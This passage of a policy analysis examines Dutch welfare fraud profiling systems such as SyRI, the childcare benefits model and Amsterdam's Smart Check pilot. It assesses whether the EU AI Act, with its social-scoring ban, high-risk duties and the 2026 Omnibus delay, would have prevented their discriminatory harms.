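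EDRi's narrow definition of AI had a similar flaw. The State called SyRI a "simple decision tree", and software that adds up points for indicators is very simple, so a ministry could have argued that EDRi wanted to leave such systems out. By August 2021 EDRi had changed its position and welcomed the Commission's broad definition, though it did not explain why. In 2025 Amnesty International Nederland, Bits of Freedom and NJCM asked for a broad reading because of another Dutch scandal. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency DUO used fixed rules to choose which students to visit at home, to check whether they had really moved out of their parents' house. The rules took account of the type of education and the distance to the parents' address, and they discriminated against students without any machine learning.

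The two cases are good evidence for the value of impact assessments. The Hague court criticised the State for not assessing each SyRI project separately, and EDRi wanted an assessment before anyone put a high-risk system into use. (In 2020 it had wanted one for every system.) Assessing the tax authority's model should have led officials to ask, as the regulator later did, why they needed to know whether someone was Dutch when they could have checked for lawful residence. But an authority that assesses itself may get the facts wrong, as the tax authority did in 2017 when it denied holding data on dual nationality. Publishing the assessment and consulting affected groups, as EDRi insisted, would therefore have mattered more than the form itself. The assessment EDRi proposed would also have covered indirect consequences, which could have included the rule that turned small errors into enormous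 debts.

A register would have added less in SyRI's case, because the minister already announced each project and the secret part was the risk model. EDRi's August proposal for a register covered a system's purpose and a contact point, which would not have met the court's objection. The November statement came closer to meeting it, because the signatories also wanted developers to publish a system's general logic and main design choices.

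The SyRI case most directly supports the demand for notice, because the ministry did not have to tell anyone about a risk report. In August 2021 EDRi wanted public authorities to notify everyone affected by "a decision made by the system". The government could have replied that SyRI made no decisions, and that most of the people whose data it processed were never the subject of a risk report. The November statement avoids this problem because it would require notice for all high-risk systems.

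The two cases give weaker support to EDRi's demand for a right to complain. Dutch law already allowed organisations to challenge SyRI in court, and they won after almost two years. The parents could also go to court, but until October 2019 judges upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law. A new right to complain about AI would not have changed that reading. Combined with a right to an explanation, which the November statement also demanded, it could have helped parents find out that a model had selected them.

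EDRi should have put more weight on the demand for evidence that a system works, which the SyRI case supports well. Chander asked for scientific and policy evidence to be a condition of legality, which the Hague court had not required. SyRI's record is a good reason to go further than the court did.

### Why EDRi wanted more than safeguards

The Dutch court left room for a new version of SyRI with better safeguards. Chander argued that the law should prevent systematic harm. In August 2021 EDRi said it did not trust technical safeguards to do this, because developers can test data for bias, measure accuracy and write documentation but can't see how an agency will use the system. A tool can pass every test and still add to discrimination if officials use it mainly against people who already face discrimination. EDRi also objected that allowing a harmful system leaves its victims, and the organisations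 that support them, to seek redress afterwards.

EDRi also objected that scoring reduces a person's life to a few measurable indicators and may violate their dignity even if nobody can prove harm. This objection is too broad, because it applies to any means-tested benefit. All such benefits reduce people to figures for income, rent and household size, and a welfare state could hardly function without doing so. The argument about context is better, and SyRI's use in selected poor districts illustrates it, although the judges did not think such targeting was always disproportionate.

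Events after the judgment gave campaigners a more practical reason for a ban. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* describes how SyRI-style profiling resurfaced in the Netherlands despite the ruling. According to Amnesty International Nederland, Bits of Freedom and NJCM, about 170 municipalities and several national agencies work together under Section 64 of the SUWI Act, which the court left in force, and use risk analysis to choose whom to investigate. In December 2020 the highest Dutch court for social security cases could not rule out that one such project, in Eindhoven, had selected a Moroccan-Dutch family for discriminatory reasons. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) adds that governments introduce risk profiling without checking whether they need it, partly because they assume technology is neutral. If authorities disregard the safeguards they already have,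 adding more may achieve little. They could disregard a ban too, but a regulator can more easily establish whether a system is running than whether its safeguards are adequate.

### The case for allowing fraud detection

Supporters of risk profiling argue that authorities have to choose whom to check. The Hague court accepted that the State needed something like SyRI. In February 2026 NPD, a network of Dutch public service providers, called automated risk selection essential and endorsed five safeguards proposed by the data protection regulator. But it admitted that the best way to apply them was still under discussion six years after the SyRI judgment, and this weakens its case for continuing automated risk selection in the meantime.

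*Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, by the members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, proposes a law that would require scientific testing of the government's risk-profiling algorithms. They argue that profiling can make social provision more effective and affordable and can counter misuse, and they want the tests to protect equal treatment. In February 2025, Kathmann told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that the government must be open about any use of algorithms to select people for fraud checks. Parliament adopted their motion on 6 March. According to a government letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, the motion calls for people to be told when automated risk selection has led to a decision and how they can object. EDRi's demand for notice has therefore won support from politicians who do not want to abolish profiling.

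In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a state commission on discrimination and racism, also urged the government to halt its current data-driven profiling, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). The commission argued that profiles repeatedly single out the same groups, that people lack legal protection, and that compensating victims can cost billions. On 10 June Beckerman (2026), in the motion *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, asked the government to carry out the commission's recommendations.

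A ban on profiling algorithms would still leave officials to decide whom to check. The benefits scandal suggests that relying on their own judgment could be worse, since officials picked out Ghanaians and Bulgarians without using the risk model. Random checks would avoid this but would find less fraud than a good model, though the government never showed that SyRI was a good model.

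## Would the AI Act stop such systems today?

The AI Act would probably not have banned SyRI or the tax authority's risk classification model. If the law counted them as AI, they would have been high-risk systems, which public bodies may use if they meet duties such as documentation, human oversight and registration. Those duties do not apply to new systems until December 2027, and public bodies have until August 2030 to make most older ones comply.

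### What EDRi got

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans social scoring. It covers AI that evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time" by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is either unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour, or happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. Lawmakers adopted about half of what EDRi proposed in 2021. They removed the word "trustworthiness" and included companies, but they kept the time period and the score and did not mention risk.

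EDRi did not get a ban on AI that decides who receives benefits. Annex III of the AI Act lists as high-risk any AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. A provider can normally avoid the high-risk label by showing that its system does only a minor task, but under Article 6(3) this exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people.

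Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it and what they will do if things go wrong. EDRi wanted authorities to publish these assessments and consult affected groups. The Act requires only a published summary, and critics quoted by Computer Weekly objected that authorities need not involve anyone from outside. Many authorities may do the assessment badly. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, users and experts and found that many did not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

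EDRi did better on registration. Under Article 49, both the provider and the public authority must register a high-risk welfare system in an EU database, and the entry must briefly describe the data the system uses and its operating logic. This is close to what EDRi and its allies demanded in November 2021. But the public cannot see the entries for police and migration systems.

The Act also includes most of the notice requirements EDRi wanted. Article 26 requires authorities to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of the decision. Anyone can complain to the supervising authority about a breach of the Act. But according to Computer Weekly, organisations can represent victims only where consumer rights are involved,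 which is little help to someone on social assistance.

The Act does not meet EDRi's demand for evidence that a system serves its purpose. A provider must declare how accurate its system is, but does not have to show that the system finds more fraud than random checks would. SyRI would not have broken the law merely by failing to uncover any new fraud.

Digital rights groups were disappointed with the Act. Aszódi (2024), in *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, compared it with the demands of the coalition to which Berlin-based AlgorithmWatch had belonged and found "many missed opportunities". In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi and eight other organisations credited the original law with "limited achievements" but thought its shortcomings kept it from being "truly rights-enhancing". They called the Article 6(3) exemption a huge victory for industry lobbyists. That is a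 fair complaint about the Act in general, but it matters less for fraud detection because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

### Would the Act have counted them as AI?

The Act defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. SyRI was probably not AI if officials chose the indicators, points and cut-off by hand, because the software then only added up the points, but it probably was if software worked out the points from past data. The State never disclosed the model, so nobody outside government can tell which method it used.

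The Act does cover some systems that learn nothing from data. It has separate data rules for high-risk systems built without training, and the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have encoded, as a type of AI. But adding up points involves very little reasoning, so a system that only does this may not count as AI. The same applies to the fixed rules that the student finance agency DUO used to select students for home visits, even though those rules discriminated for eleven years.

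The tax authority's model is easier to classify as AI, because staff trained it on examples and regularly retrained it. A ministry might still argue that it falls outside the definition, because the Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude some simple statistical methods and mention logistic regression, a standard way to turn weighted indicators into a score between 0 and 1. The model's scorecard may well have worked like this. However, that passage is about speeding up mathematical optimisation, so it would be a stretch to apply it to a model that ranks parents by risk.

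FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes. The loophole here is serious because a crude points system can do as much harm as a sophisticated model. A system outside the definition would still have to comply with data protection law, which the Dutch regulator enforced against the childcare benefits system, and with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which the Hague court ruled against SyRI.

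### SyRI under the Act

If SyRI was AI, the best argument that it was also banned social scoring is that it combined data about education, debts, housing and civic integration, which people had supplied for other purposes. The law blog Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Commission's guidelines on the bans, also from February 2025, treat profiling as a form of evaluation. According to Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses*, the guidelines also give the example that authorities may not estimate how likely someone is to commit welfare fraud from irrelevant details, such as their skin colour, origin or social media activity.

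The government would reply that SyRI used relevant data for a lawful purpose. The guidelines allow fraud detection that serves a clearly defined purpose and follows EU and national law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A mismatch between two benefit claims is plainly relevant to fraud, but it is harder to say why someone's education or civic integration record would be. Whether the Act would stop SyRI therefore depends on the indicators used in each project, which the State kept secret.

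This defence is also somewhat circular. SyRI had a basis in national law until a court held that the law breached the Convention, so officials could have claimed the exception throughout the years they used it. The guidelines are also not binding, as an official told reporters (BusinessWorld, *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*). A court could read the ban more strictly, as Amnesty International Nederland, Bits of Freedom and NJCM want, but the Commission's reading makes regulators unlikely to treat all risk profiling in welfare as social scoring.

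SyRI would then have been high-risk, at least where it looked for benefit fraud. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May, evaluating eligibility includes checks after a benefit has been granted, which may lead to repayment. But SyRI could also be used to enforce tax and labour law. A project with only those aims might have fallen outside Annex III, even if it used the same data on the same residents.

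The high-risk duties would have met some of the Hague court's objections. The ministry would have had to describe SyRI's data and general logic in the EU database and tell people that it was using the system on them, instead of leaving them to find an announcement in the Government Gazette. However, the ministry could still have kept the indicators and weights secret, and residents could have asked for an explanation only after a decision. It is arguable whether a risk report counts as a decision, since the Hague court thought the report significantly affected private life, but the report led only to an investigation.

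The court also criticised the State for making one general data protection assessment instead of one for each project. Article 27 might not have changed this, because it applies to the first use of a system and lets an authority rely on an earlier assessment "in similar cases". A ministry could argue that projects in different poor districts are similar cases. The Act also would not have supplied the independent review that the court found missing. For welfare systems, providers check their own compliance, and an authority only has to notify the regulator of the results of its impact assessment, not get approval.

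### The tax authority's model under the Act

The Commission's draft guidelines describe a system very like the tax authority's. It looks for irregularities or signs of fraud in benefit applications and flags some for a human official to investigate. The Commission classes this as high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend payment. The classification applies even with human review, so it covers systems left out of EDRi's 2020 red line, which was limited to AI that "solely" determines access to services.

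A charge of social scoring would be difficult to prove, because the tax authority took its data from the applications it was checking. Campaigners could argue that the extra checks on foreign parents were unjustified, since the regulator found the nationality indicator unnecessary and discriminatory. They could also point to the ruinous repayments, but a court would have to decide whether the score had "led to" them, since they followed from the authority's all-or-nothing reading of benefits law.

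As a high-risk system, the model would probably have had to change in two ways. First, a provider must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The tax authority would have had this duty because it built the model for its own use, and an honest examination should have led it to question the nationality indicator. Second, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output. An official who received a high score without knowing which indicators had produced it could hardly do that.

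All this relies on honest self-assessment, which is hard to trust after the tax authority gave false answers in 2017. Under the Act, supplying incorrect information to a regulator can lead to a fine, and anti-discrimination bodies can obtain documents through the regulator. The truth might have come out sooner with these powers, but only if someone had asked for the information.

The Act would have done even less about the repayments. An impact assessment has to identify likely harm to the people affected, so a careful official might have noted that a small mistake could cost a poor family its whole year's benefit. But the Act would not have obliged the tax authority to change its reading of the law, nor would it have covered officials' manual searches for Ghanaian and Bulgarian applicants.

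### The delay

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed these duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for welfare and other Annex III systems.

The Act generally does not apply to a high-risk system already in service on the starting date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such a change, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline was already in the original Act, but the Omnibus lets more systems benefit from it. A municipality that launches a fraud model in November 2027 can now wait until August 2030, but under the old timetable it would have had to comply from the first day. The preamble extends the later deadline to subsequent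 copies of the same unchanged system, so another municipality could adopt the model in 2029 and also have until August 2030.

The delay formally covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and most duties, including the impact assessment and notice. Registration and the right to an explanation are elsewhere in the Act, but they depend on the high-risk classification rules, so in practice they will probably be delayed too.

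The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that tell providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise providers. Lawmakers argued that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs without good reason. EDRi answered that the EU should have provided guidance and resources on time instead of reopening a law that had barely begun to apply. It also warned that the new date gives providers an incentive to rush systems onto the market before December 2027.

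The case for delay is reasonable for accuracy and cybersecurity, where providers need to know what to test, but weak for notice and impact assessments. An authority can tell parents that software is scoring them, and write down what happens to the people it flags, without a European technical standard.

EDRi urged the European Parliament to reject the whole package, though it welcomed the decision to keep the impact assessment and the duty to register systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission had wanted to delete the registration duty. But providers no longer have to state in the register why a system is exempt or in which countries it is available. Authorities may now also refer to an existing data protection assessment, or copy parts of it, in their fundamental rights assessment. EDRi fears that some will treat this as permission to skip the fundamental rights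 assessment. The amended text doesn't allow that, but it does make it easier to present a thin assessment as a full one.

### Dutch rules since SyRI

The data-sharing bill that the Dutch government sent to parliament in April 2020 became the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS), which critics call "Super SyRI". The Senate passed it in June 2024 and it took effect in 2025. It gives four kinds of existing alliance a legal basis for pooling and analysing personal data. These alliances deal mainly with financial crime, organised crime and people with complex care and safety problems, and private parties such as banks can take part in some of them.

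The WGS has safeguards that the SyRI legislation lacked. The alliances may not use algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check, must have a person review the result of an automated analysis before sharing it, and must undergo regular privacy audits. A committee also advises on whether the processing is lawful, but like SyRI's steering group it has no veto. The nickname exaggerates the resemblance in one respect, because the WGS is not mainly a welfare law.

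The government also opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, initially without a legal duty to publish. One entry describes Smart Check, a model Amsterdam wanted to use to select social assistance applications for investigation. The city disclosed that the model was trained on historical data and used 15 data points, and that staff had analysed it for bias by age, country of birth and nationality. This is far more than the State disclosed about SyRI, but applicants could not learn from it whether the model would treat them fairly once it was running.

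### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to investigate fewer welfare applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts how the city gave journalists the model's code and ran their tests on its data. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of machine learning that shows how much each feature adds to a score. None of its features recorded gender or ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

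The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. Investigators then checked which flags were right. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differed on every measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
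| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of blameless applicants who were wrongly flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the others. Amsterdam chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off on that measure, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

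Equalising the third measure would still have left a gap in the fourth. The table implies that 53.0% of Dutch applicants and 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants were blameless (13.70 ÷ 25.86 and 17.68 ÷ 43.88). If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged about 28% of blameless Dutch applicants (15 ÷ 53.0) and 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants (15 ÷ 40.3). As long as the share of applications that merit investigation differs between the groups, no adjustment can equalise both measures unless the model never wrongly flags anyone. That difference came from investigators' judgments, which may have been biased.

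The city corrected the model by giving some training examples more weight and others less, to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion. In tests, this removed most of the gap. From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the chance of finding a problem in each one hardly changed. The city announced in late November that it was shelving the project.

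Part of the failure was ordinary miscalibration. More than half of the training examples merited investigation, while staff had previously flagged only about 7% of recipients, so the model flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have fixed this, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

City officials had believed they could prevent fraud while protecting people's rights, according to the account republished by the Pulitzer Center. They stopped after the pilot because they concluded that the model was neither fair nor effective enough. Supporters of safeguards can reasonably count that as a success, since Rotterdam had never tested whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. But Lighthouse Reports concludes that correcting a model for one group or one definition of fairness can make it worse for another, so somebody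 has to make a political choice about whom to protect. The caseworkers were biased too, wrongly investigating women more often than men, though they seemed to treat non-Dutch applicants better than the first model did.

The pilot also complicates EDRi's objections to the Omnibus. The new law lets more authorities process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. EDRi worries that this will make using such data routine. But Amsterdam found the bias in its model only because it knew applicants' nationality, and testing directly for ethnic bias will require even more sensitive information.

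Amsterdam did much of what the AI Act will require, years before it had to. The Act would probably not have forced the city to abandon its model, because the law sets no limit on how much error rates may differ between groups and does not require software to do better than the officials it replaces.
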